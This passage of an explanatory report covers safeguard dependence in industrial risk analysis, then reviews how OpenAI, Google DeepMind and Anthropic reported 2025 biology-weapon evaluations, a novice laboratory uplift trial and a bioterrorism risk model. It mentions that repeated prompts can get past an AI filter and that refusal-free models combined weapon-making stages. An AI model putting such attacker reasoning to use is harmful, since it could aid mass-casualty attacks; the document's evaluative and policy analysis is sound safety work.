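Now suppose that the reactor's alarm and shut-off both read the same pressure sensor, and that the sensor is faulty 2% of the time. Both safeguards are then useless 2% of the time, and in the other 98% they fail together only by coincidence:

0.1 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0021 a year

The reactor now bursts about once in 480 years instead of once in 10,000, so the risk is about twenty times higher. This is a common-cause failure, like the wrongly fitted part that disabled both pumps in the nuclear example.

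The shared fault also changes which improvements are worth making. Making the shut-off ten times as reliable would lower the figure only from 0.0021 to 0.0020. Giving the alarm and the shut-off separate sensors, each only as reliable as the old one, would lower it to about 0.00035.

Many plants have safeguards that share some component. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* points out that treating these safeguards as independent may understate the risk, but giving no credit for a partly dependent one overstates it. For the reactor, an analyst who ignored the alarm and counted only the shut-off, with its unreliable sensor, would get 0.003 a year, which is too high but much closer to the true figure than 0.0001.

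The company needs both the 0.1 and the 0.0021. It can work out from the 0.1 that the safeguards together must fail no more than 1 time in 1,000 to meet its target, and from the 0.0021 that they fail about 1 time in 48. Someone who had only the 0.1 might close a plant that good safeguards could make safe enough.

Someone who had only the residual risk would know how risky the plant is today, but not how much that depends on the safeguards. A different reactor with no safeguards, where dangerous pressure arises only 0.0021 times a year, would be equally risky. But if careless maintenance leaves the shared sensor faulty 4% of the time instead of 2%, the risk at the first reactor nearly doubles, while the risk at the second stays the same. The company ought to inspect the first plant's safeguards much more often, but it couldn't tell this from the residual risk alone.

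### Which safeguards count

A company can't lower its risk estimate for every precaution it takes. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) lists seven core attributes a safeguard must have before an analyst may count it. The most important are independence, effectiveness and auditability.

An independent safeguard doesn't rely on whatever started the accident or on any other safeguard the analyst has counted. In Chambers's depot, the high-level alarm gets its reading from the same gauge that operators use to fill the tank. If the gauge sticks, the alarm doesn't sound, so Chambers gives it no credit against that cause. Regulators can also require separation. A draft by UKOPA (2008), the British pipeline operators' association, sets out a recommendation that depots like Buncefield fit automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge.

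A safeguard counts as effective only if it can stop the accident when it works as designed. The second operator's level check at the depot counts only if he can stop the flow before the tank overflows. Even a perfectly reliable daily check would be ineffective if the tank could overflow between checks.

Auditability means that people can confirm the claimed performance. Primatech, a safety consultancy, says this includes periodic checks that the safeguard works, that it achieves the claimed failure rate, and that testing and maintenance are taking place. But to show with 95% confidence that a shut-off fails no more than 1 time in 100, engineers would need about 300 tests without a failure. Testing one shut-off once a year would take about 300 years, so companies have to pool records from similar equipment and argue that the conditions are alike.

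In practice, companies often failed these tests. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 analyses that fuel companies sent to the regulator after Buncefield. Many didn't show that their safeguards were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller seemed to serve more than one. One company counted the failure of its gauge as a cause of overflow, then counted the gauge's own alarm as a safeguard. It also claimed that staff training and fire alarms together cut the risk tenfold. The reviewers advised it to drop both claims. Only one of the 15 analyses included a sensitivity analysis.

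The estimates of risk before safeguards were no better, ranging from about once in 26 years to once in almost 5 million years. The depots differed in their fuels and in how often they filled their tanks, but it is hard to believe that their risks differed by a factor of 180,000. The reviewers found unsuitable data in most of the analyses. They also found that some analysts had broken a cause into several smaller errors, assumed that these were independent, and multiplied their probabilities into an unrealistically low figure. A low starting figure makes weak safeguards look sufficient, so a company can avoid buying a better shut-off by understating the initial risk, even if it describes its existing shut-off accurately.

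Although few of the numbers deserved much trust, 11 of the 15 analyses recommended a new or better protection system, which the reviewers thought sensible given the problems.

### When someone wants the accident to happen

A safeguard's failure rate is an average over the occasions when a plant needs it. The timing of an accident doesn't depend on whether the safeguard is working, but an attacker can choose when to attack and try again if the first attempt fails.

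Suppose that, instead of a random rise in pressure, the threat is a saboteur who tries to burst the reactor once every ten years on average, and that the sensor never fails. If he makes one attempt each time, the safeguards fail 1 time in 1,000 and the reactor bursts 0.0001 times a year, as before. If he makes 100 independent attempts each time, he succeeds about 10% of the time, just as repeated prompts can get past an AI filter, and the reactor bursts nearly 0.01 times a year. If the shared sensor can fail after all, and he can see when it is out of order, he waits until then and always succeeds. The reactor then bursts 0.1 times a year, the same rate as with no safeguards.

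Retries may not be independent, either. The 2007 edition of the device standard distinguishes random faults, such as a worn-out circuit, from systematic faults, which cause a failure whenever particular conditions arise and otherwise stay hidden. One of its examples is a hepatitis test that misses some new variants of the virus. If 1 infected patient in 1,000 has such a variant, the test misses 1 infection in 1,000, but repeating it doesn't help that patient because it fails every time. An attacker looks for conditions that reliably cause a failure, and once he finds them, the average failure rate no longer describes his chances of success.

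The 2007 edition states that there is no agreed way to calculate how often systematic faults occur, and lists sabotage among the events whose probability is very difficult to estimate. For severe harms of this sort, it recommends a reasonable worst-case estimate. It also states that in some cases manufacturers may find it convenient to set the probability to one and concentrate on preventing the hazard or limiting the harm. Van Vroonhoven notes that sabotage can fall outside the scope of a device assessment, but that manufacturers can reasonably foresee hackers. The companion guidance from ISO (2020) has an annex on security risks.

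Setting the probability to one makes a device that any teenager could tamper with look as dangerous as one that a team of specialists would need a year to tamper with. Testing whether an attacker with a stated skill and budget can succeed is more informative, especially if the testers also record how many failed attempts he could make before someone noticed. If the reactor's guards catch the saboteur after his first failed attempt, his chance of success falls from about 10% back to 1 in 1,000, even though neither the alarm nor the shut-off is more reliable.

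## The safety results published with o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4

Between April and June 2025, three companies published safety reports on their newest models. OpenAI's report covered o3, Google DeepMind's covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's covered Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Each report gave test results on biological weapons and a decision about how dangerous the models were. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the reports were among the most detailed of their time. Meta, by contrast, mentioned expert-designed tests but gave no results, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

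None of the three companies published an estimate of how likely an attack was. They decided only whether a model had reached a capability threshold. A claim about a threshold is more modest than a claim about risk, but it still needs an argument that the scores place the model above or below the threshold.

### o3: close to the experts, below "High"

OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could meaningfully help novices to create known biological threats. OpenAI gave o3 four tests. One asked long questions about the five stages of making and releasing a weapon, and OpenAI found that a version of o3 without refusals seemed able to combine information across all five. The other three tests came with scores from human experts:

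| Test | Experts | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | Average 40% | 59% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols, written answers | Median 42%, consensus 54% | Below 42%, except for a version with web browsing and no refusals, which scored between 42% and 54% |
| Tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that people rarely write down | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% |

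OpenAI's internal safety group rated o3 below "High". The company said several tests showed its models "on the cusp" of helping novices in this way, and it expected them to cross the threshold soon. It also thought o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, but considered this risk limited because experts already know so much.

OpenAI didn't publish the scores that would have made o3 "High", or explain why o3's scores fell short. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objected that o3 had matched or clearly beaten the experts on all three tests. The table supports him on virology, but on tacit knowledge o3 beat most individual experts and not their consensus, and on the protocol test most versions scored below the median expert.

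This correction helps OpenAI less than it might seem to, because the threshold concerns novices. Suppose a novice would score 10% on the protocol test without o3 and 40% with it. The novice would still score below the median expert, but four times as high as before. Only an uplift trial would have measured that gain. Of the seven companies compared in the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had reported one.

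OpenAI also warned that its results were lower bounds. Lower bounds can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. To rule out an ability, a company needs either a reason to think its testers came close to the model's limit or a wide margin between the score and the level considered dangerous. OpenAI described its model as on the cusp, so it couldn't claim a wide margin.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: scores without a human comparison

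Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice scores in biology and chemistry for Gemini 2.5 Pro and compared them with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could see that the new model did better than the old ones, but not whether any of them did as well as a scientist.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) added human scores from other publications to Google DeepMind's chart, which had left them out. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The virology comparison favors the model because the experts took a harder version of that test. Even so, the chart looks much less reassuring with the human scores included.

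Google DeepMind said it made this decision because the model did not yet consistently or completely help people through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. This claim depends on a threat model in which certain stages stop most would-be attackers, and on Gemini not getting them through those stages. Multiple-choice results are poor evidence for this claim.

Google DeepMind also had more relevant evidence. An outside team of specialists in fields such as biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers with a set mission, limited resources and a deadline. They questioned an early version of the model, tried to build a workable plan from its answers, and had the plan graded for scientific and logistical feasibility. The model often gave accurate information, but the steps it described were too broad to enable an attacker. Google DeepMind didn't publish the grades or say what grade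 would have been worrying, so readers can't tell how close the plans came to that level.

Google DeepMind explained a result on AI research better in the same report. Gemini's best runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning tasks, scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions, but the model stayed below the company's alert threshold. Google DeepMind explained that it had deliberately set the threshold above human performance because the tasks were short and self-contained, which made them unusually easy for AI. Readers can see this reasoning and disagree with it, and the report needed to give them a similar explanation for biology.

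### Claude 4: one model cleared, the other not

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and then use it. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 was below this threshold. It could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached it, so it released Opus 4 with Level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

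Anthropic published more of its reasoning than the other two companies, including a threat model and a threshold for most of its tests. It distinguished rule-out tests, in which a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability, from rule-in tests, in which a high score shows that it has one. These are some of the results:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial, score relative to people without Claude | Up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
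| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | Below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 63.5% | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average, 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Four sets of laboratory questions | Human level on all four | Not reached | Reached on three |

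The two decisions are hard to derive from this table. Both models were on the safe side of the threshold in the planning trial, and they tied on the weapons questions. Both outscored the experts on virology, but so had an older model, Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic said that test was no longer informative. The long virology tasks separate the two models best, but Sonnet 4 scored too high on both tasks to be ruled out. Its scores fell between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds, where Anthropic's own rules called for further evaluation. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was still below the rule-in threshold, but this doesn't show that the model is safe.

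Further evidence came from biosecurity specialists at the consultancy Deloitte, who found Sonnet 4 about as capable as Sonnet 3.7, which was already on the market, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. That is a reasonable argument for clearing Sonnet 4. But Anthropic didn't state how much weight it gave the specialists' view, or what results would have made Sonnet 4 fail.

The planning trial is also flawed, because no score could reach its danger threshold. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group, which had only basic internet resources, scored 25% on average. People who also had Sonnet 4 without its safeguards scored 42%, and those with Opus 4 scored 63%. The threshold was five times the control score, or 125%. The blog post *Claude 4 You* pointed this out, and Anthropic conceded in a reply printed there that the measure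 was "a bit weird in the way it caps out".

The small groups are a bigger problem. Anthropic gave the control group's score as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true score were 12%, the uplift would be 5.3 times for Opus 4 and 3.5 times for Sonnet 4, both above the acceptable limit of 2.8. If it were 38%, the uplifts would be 1.7 and 1.1. The trial could not reliably show whether either model was above or below the limit, so Anthropic was right not to treat Opus 4's measured uplift of 2.53 as a pass.

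The threshold for the weapons questions is also odd. A model as good as the experts would probably beat them on about half of the 33 questions, and both Claude models did roughly that. Anthropic required 27, which is well above expert level. A high threshold may be justified, because answering questions about weapons is easier than making one, but Anthropic didn't explain its choice. It also considered the grading unreliable.

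Anthropic wrote that the figures of 2.8 and 5 came from its threat analysis, which it did not publish. It was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world, and its best estimates came from "a probabilistic model". Anthropic had at least tried to connect its test results to real attacks through this model, but readers had no way to check how.

### How hard the testers tried

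Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies don't explain why strong results indicate safety. He also argued that their testers brought out too little of what the models can do. He said he had cherry-picked his examples because companies publish too little for a systematic check, but some of the differences are very large.

Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research, then recalculated it to account for several attempts and got about 0.72. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report describes the newer method. The model has 32 hours in total, which it can divide into, for example, 43 runs of 45 minutes, and on most tasks only the best run in the sample counts.

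Differences between testers can be just as large. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured a score of 0.21 for one version of Claude and 0.24 for its successor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had measured 0.51 for the earlier version. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but according to Stein-Perlman it didn't explain why.

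Counting the best of many attempts is fair only if an attacker could tell which attempt was best. A programmer can run 43 versions of a program and keep the fastest. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but its best answers out of 30 attempts scored 0.81. Anthropic relied on the average because an attacker could not check the answers. On the long virology tasks, it was more cautious and counted the best of five attempts. How a test should be scored therefore depends on the threat model, in particular on what the attacker can check and how much a wrong answer would set him back.

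Most of Stein-Perlman's evidence on elicitation concerns AI research rather than biology. It shows that testers can underestimate a model severalfold, but not that they did so in the biology tests. The biology section of the Claude report has a smaller example. Anthropic normally gives its models search tools for knowledge tests, but it ran the four sets of laboratory questions without search or bioinformatics tools. Opus 4 stayed below the threshold only because it interpreted figures poorly.

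### What a complete report would contain

Stein-Perlman wanted companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), turns this request into a checklist. They drew it up with advice from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers tests made up of set questions or tasks in chemistry and biology, but not red-teaming or uplift trials. A report can earn a full point, half a point or nothing on each of the 28 criteria.

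One criterion is whether the report states which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the company chose them before the test. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, the company registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. The test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails it would almost certainly fail in a laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence of danger and leads to further tests. A few sentences like these would have answered much of the criticism of the o3 report.

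Reed and colleagues compared the three reports of spring 2025 with the standard. These are their most specific findings on each part of it:

| Part of STREAM | What a report should contain | What the three reports contained |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The threat model, the scores that would matter, and a sample question | No sample questions |
| Test design and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders worked, and changes to the usual method | For o3, a clear account of changes to the protocol test, but not of the effect of using an easier form of the virology test |
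| Elicitation | The model version, active safeguards, and how testers brought out its ability | No full account of elicitation |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, with their uncertainty | Labelled confidence intervals on the virology test for Gemini only |
| Baseline | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out | Human scores on the virology test for o3 and Claude, but not Gemini |
| Interpretation | A conclusion tied to the evidence, what would have changed it, and any disagreements | No concrete statement of what would have changed the conclusion |

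Of the 23 criteria in this comparison, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Fewer criteria were met for any single test. The o3 report met or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for the protocol test and 8 of 22 for the long questions about weapons. For their best-documented tests, the Claude report met or partly met 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19.

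The virology test shows how much a missing detail can matter. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, on which o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59%. The test's makers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, recommend a harder version in which the model has to pick out every correct answer. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Anyone reading OpenAI's figures would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, though the easier version could probably no longer measure progress.

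Reed and colleagues helped to write the standard they were applying, and they accept that others might grade some items differently. They sent their judgments to the companies and considered any objections before finishing. A larger limitation is that STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a company could get full marks for describing a bad test perfectly. The Gemini and Claude decisions also depended partly on work by outside specialists, which the standard doesn't cover. Low marks therefore show only that readers couldn't check a decision, which may still have been right.

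### How developers rule danger out

The companies' best defence is that most of their tests can only rule danger out. A model that can't answer textbook questions about viruses is unlikely to be much use in a laboratory, but one that answers them well may still be no use there. On this view, critics are wrong to treat high scores as proof of danger.

Once a model passes a rule-out test, the test can no longer support a claim of safety, and the company needs different evidence. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes three ways to get it.

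A relative assessment compares a new model with one that the developer has already judged safe. The Sonnet 4 decision is probably best read this way, because Sonnet 4 did only a little better than Sonnet 3.7 in most biology tests. The weakness of this approach is that small increases can add up over successive models. In the planning trial, uplift rose from 1.53 times with Sonnet 3.7 to 1.70 times with Sonnet 4. Six increases of that proportion, starting from 1.53, would bring uplift to 2.9 times, above Anthropic's acceptable limit, even though no model was much better than the one before. Anthropic acknowledged a similar danger in its creative biology test, so it didn't treat the result as strong evidence.

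A bottleneck assessment tests a skill whose absence stops most attackers. Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini has this form. The forum suggests using expert performance as the threshold. If a novice with the model does far worse than an expert, the bottleneck is still there. This assumes that people well below expert level don't pose an unacceptable risk. The threshold also becomes less useful as models approach expert scores, which o3 had already done.

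In a threat simulation, people attempt a harmless stand-in for a large part of an attack, some with the model and some without. Anthropic's planning trial is a partial example because it ended with a written plan. Laboratory trials also test whether people can carry out a plan. Simulations depend least on guesses about which skill matters most, but they are slow and expensive.

The forum admits that one of the hardest problems is to decide what score would mean a real reduction in the barriers to an attack. It also thinks companies should keep some of the answer private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts information into three tiers:

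- Companies can tell the public about their general methods, the models tested, the main findings, human baselines and the limits of the study, and give a sample question with any dangerous details removed.
- They should share full threat models, detailed methods and the detailed interpretation of results only with trusted parties, such as government agencies and selected researchers.
- They should keep specific weaknesses, training data and private test questions to themselves and those directly responsible for safety.

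The middle tier contains most of what the critics found missing. But all three reports also left out details that the forum considers safe to publish. None included a sample question, and Gemini's lacked human scores. The forum also reports that some experts want more openness when a company claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and evidence that a model can't do something should help an attacker less than evidence that it can.

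### Why the link was missing

A company has good reason to keep a detailed threat model secret, because it might direct an attacker to the most promising route. Anthropic kept some thresholds and results private for this reason but shared its full assessment with outside testing partners. STREAM still gives a company credit when it omits a sensitive detail, if an independent body has seen the detail and vouches for it in the report. But the need for secrecy doesn't explain why Google DeepMind left out human scores that other researchers had already published.

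Saturated tests made the scores hard to interpret. When even older models beat the experts, a test can't show which new model is dangerous, and the company has to rely on judgment. It could still state the evidence behind that judgment. Companies also need to explain what happens when a model passes a threshold. Both Claude 4 models passed the threshold on a programming test that Anthropic used to rule out a certain level of autonomy, and Anthropic then declared the test saturated and no longer valid for that purpose. That may have been right, but if a company retires tests whenever a model passes them, its thresholds don't constrain it much.

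Haste clearly played a part. In April 2025 Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released the model without a safety report, despite promising at the White House in 2023 to publish one with every major new model. McCaslin and colleagues describe teams that test and write under intense time pressure. But looking up a few human scores would have taken an afternoon, and Google DeepMind published its detailed report eleven weeks after the Fortune article.

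Companies also have a motive to be vague, because a company that publishes the score at which it must add safeguards may have to delay a product when a model reaches it. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies under evaluation have strong incentives to influence what gets reported. It proposes that every evaluation include a short "audit card" stating who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The card should also justify the choice of methods and state limitations and assumptions, including how the test relates to real outcomes.

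A review of 20 earlier evaluation reports from developers and outside testers scored their detail on several points, from 0 for no information to 2 for a thorough account. The average was 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they did it, but 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and 0.15 for how companies chose and paid the testers. The lower scores may reflect a wish to avoid awkward questions, but they could also reflect engineers' greater interest in methods than in contracts. Companies did not always follow their incentives in 2025. Anthropic accepted extra safeguards for Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI volunteered that its models were close to the threshold.

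The lack of an agreed method best explains the largest gap, between a test score and the chance of a real attack. Nobody knew how to convert one into the other with any confidence, and Anthropic said so. It explains the smaller gaps poorly. A company can publish a human score, a sample question or the result that would have changed its decision without knowing how to estimate the chance of an attack. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework provides for "indicative thresholds" set in advance, so OpenAI had something of this kind to publish. They suggest that companies publish such thresholds as a guide rather than a binding rule, which would leave room for judgment while making it obvious when a company had changed its mind.

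### What has changed since

Google DeepMind now publishes separate safety reports alongside its shorter model cards, according to its *Frontier Safety*. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, from November 2025, describes some of the modelling behind the company's thresholds. For cyberattacks, its researchers took several real high-impact attacks, worked with specialists to estimate the cost of each step, and asked how far AI could foreseeably reduce it. A test score can then inform the estimate for a particular step, because a model that does well at one step can lower the cost only of that step. The company's biology argument for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refers to attackers with low or medium resources, is more specific than its 2025 argument but rests on the same idea of a bottleneck.

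Outside testers have begun to publish their own results. SecureBio tested pre-release versions of an OpenAI model on its virology questions and other biology tests, and compared the scores with those of human specialists. The specialists often answered only some of the questions, which makes the comparison less exact. SecureBio reported this, so readers can judge the comparison for themselves.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) found that companies' thresholds and tests still differed substantially. It proposed standard attacker profiles and resource limits to make results comparable across companies. However, it relied on the 2025 findings for evidence that no report met the STREAM criteria.

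The largest change is in what the companies are trying to show. OpenAI's forecast about o3 proved correct, and the company has since rated GPT-5.5 "High" in biology. In 2025 Anthropic cleared Sonnet 4 for release without the stronger safeguards, arguing that the model lacked a dangerous ability. Anthropic reports that it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as the larger Claude Opus 5, and treated the model as having a level of ability it calls CB-1. A company that assumes its model has the dangerous ability must instead show that its safeguards work, and it still has to rule out the next threshold up, such as helping experts to design new weapons.

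## Bioterrorism: from a laboratory trial to expected deaths

The companies that published biology scores in the spring of 2025 did not know how much a high-scoring model would help a beginner in a real laboratory. That summer Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran a trial to find out, using some of the same models. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how much more likely an epidemic would become and how many more people would die if AI did help. Together, the trial and the estimate cover nearly every step from a test score to a risk claim, though only for one kind of attack. They are not fully independent, because Righetti, who works at the nonprofit GovAI, was also a senior author of the trial.

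### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people recruited around Boston, most of them undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. The trial randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, all running without their safety filters.

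The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. Without instruction, they attempted five tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

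Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, all except DNA assembly. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the AI group's favour about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was 79.7% to 62.5%, which is less plausibly due to chance, though the people who dropped out may have differed between the groups. AI users also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

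Only nine participants succeeded at the core tasks. As Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out, one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead, at 7.8%. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

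Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical analysis that they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range from 0.69 to 2.35. The best guess is a modest benefit, but AI may have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. The raw counts alone are compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to about 7 points higher.

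The participants' job was easier than an attacker's in some ways. They didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project, and the DNA assembly was simpler than in real work. But it was harder in others. They had 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, while a determined attacker could spend a year, and the rules forbade them to study at home. They got four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of the AI group never gave a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case.

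### Why good scores didn't help more

By the time of the trial, o3 could match a team of top virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. Hong and colleagues suggest that such tests make models look more helpful than they are because experts write the questions. Unlike experts, beginners often don't know which details to mention and don't notice when an answer is wrong. Written advice may also teach manual skills poorly. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to see AI as less useful, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

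Much of the early commentary on the trial blamed the novices' lack of hands-on skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' chat logs and notebooks for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, and found a second cause. The first step of the DNA task, choosing the right pieces and the right way to join them, needed only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right pieces because their requests included them. Only 12 of the 56 (21%) finished the task, so the manual work looked like the main obstacle.

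The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method. If all 12 successes came from those 29, 41% of the people who started correctly managed the manual part. This may overstate what an average beginner could do, because people who got the first step right were perhaps more careful in general. Still, many of the others failed at a step where AI should have been most useful, and the models had often given them wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find a larger effect.

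Novices already gain far more from AI on tasks they can do entirely on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks in biology. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, according to a review of the field, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). A company that tested only this kind of work would conclude that its model helps novices a great deal, while a company that repeated Active Site's trial might conclude that it helps them hardly at all, and both could be right about the tasks they tested.

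Evidence from newer models is thin so far. In November 2026, the AI developer Reflection published its *Beam Model Technical Report*, which describes a small trial in which novices wrote a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus but did no laboratory work. The trial tested whether the company's model, Beam, helped them more than Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but it reported a small sample and one large outlier, and a trial like that could easily miss a real effect. Reflection says its laboratory trials, for more capable models, are at an early stage.

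Such trials take a long time to arrange. METR (2026) says Active Site's trial took a team of four more than a year of dedicated work, and that finding people who can run one is a bigger obstacle than the cost. By the time the results appeared, in February 2026, the companies had replaced most of the models used in the trial. Written tests are quick enough to keep up, but *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the tasks in these tests no longer distinguish one model from another. The recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers believe are relevant to real risks. That is a reason to take the gains seriously, but researchers still have to check that belief in a laboratory.

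### From practical help to deaths per year

Righetti considers one threat, an attack by a single person or a group of up to five who make a virus and start an epidemic. He leaves out states, larger terrorist groups and other weapons, so his figures cover only part of the biological risk from AI. He estimates the deaths per year as a product of six quantities:

Deaths per year = A × L × O × R × E × D

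A is the number of people who could afford the equipment, which costs roughly $10,000 to $100,000. L is the share of them who could make a known virus if they had a working laboratory and nobody interfered. O is the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, where they would have to get materials and avoid the police. R is the share who would try in a given year. E is the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, meaning more than 10,000 deaths, and D is the number of deaths if it does.

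Righetti then imagines a future AI system that does well in two trials. In a three-month laboratory trial, it enables 10 percentage points more science graduates to make an influenza virus. In a planning trial, it helps graduates write attack plans that a panel of judges gives an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in an earlier study. His central estimates for three groups of people are below, with an arrow where AI changes them:

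| | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: could make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| O: would succeed outside the laboratory | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| R: would try, per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

For all three groups E is about 20% and D about 2.5 million, with or without AI.

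The evidence behind these numbers varies a lot. Degree statistics support A, and records of natural pandemics support D. For L, the estimates Righetti found for PhDs ranged from 11% to 75%. For O, he used other difficult crimes: 2 of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target, while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded. R is the hardest to estimate, because it concerns people who want to kill indiscriminately with a virus and would act on it. Righetti's comparisons with past terrorists and assassins gave 0.01 to 0.1 attempts per million people a year. Some experts gave figures as high as 100, which he thought unreasonable. For E, he multiplied a 40% chance that a suitable virus is already known, a 50% chance that the attacker picks it, and an 80% chance that it spreads, then rounded up the resulting 16%. He kept some of his reasoning for E private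 because it could help an attacker.

The report can be hard to follow on O. It gives the graduates' success rate as 26% in most tables, 33% in the summary and 50% in the text. The summary tables also label the row for this rate as the share who would be caught. Lewis's reviewers had similar complaints about the reactor study.

Without AI, 1% of the 20 million graduates, or 200,000 people, could make the virus, and 26% of those, or 52,000, would also manage the rest of the attack. At 0.03 attempts per million people a year, these 52,000 people would carry out about one attack every 640 years. Only 19,500 PhDs are capable of an attack, but they are ten times as likely to try, so they would carry out about one every 170 years. All three groups together would carry out about one attack every 126 years. One attack in five starts an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%.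 About three quarters of that risk comes from the PhDs.

When AI's help to attackers is included, the same calculation gives one attack in 18 years and a yearly chance of an epidemic of about 1.1%, with most of the risk now coming from the graduates. In the table, only the rise from 1% to 11% comes directly from the imagined laboratory trial, and it alone would bring the yearly chance to about 0.5%. The rest of the increase follows from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and that more people would try once they thought they could succeed. He leaves O unchanged because he expects two effects to cancel out: AI would make planning easier, but the newly capable people would be less able than those who could have managed without it.

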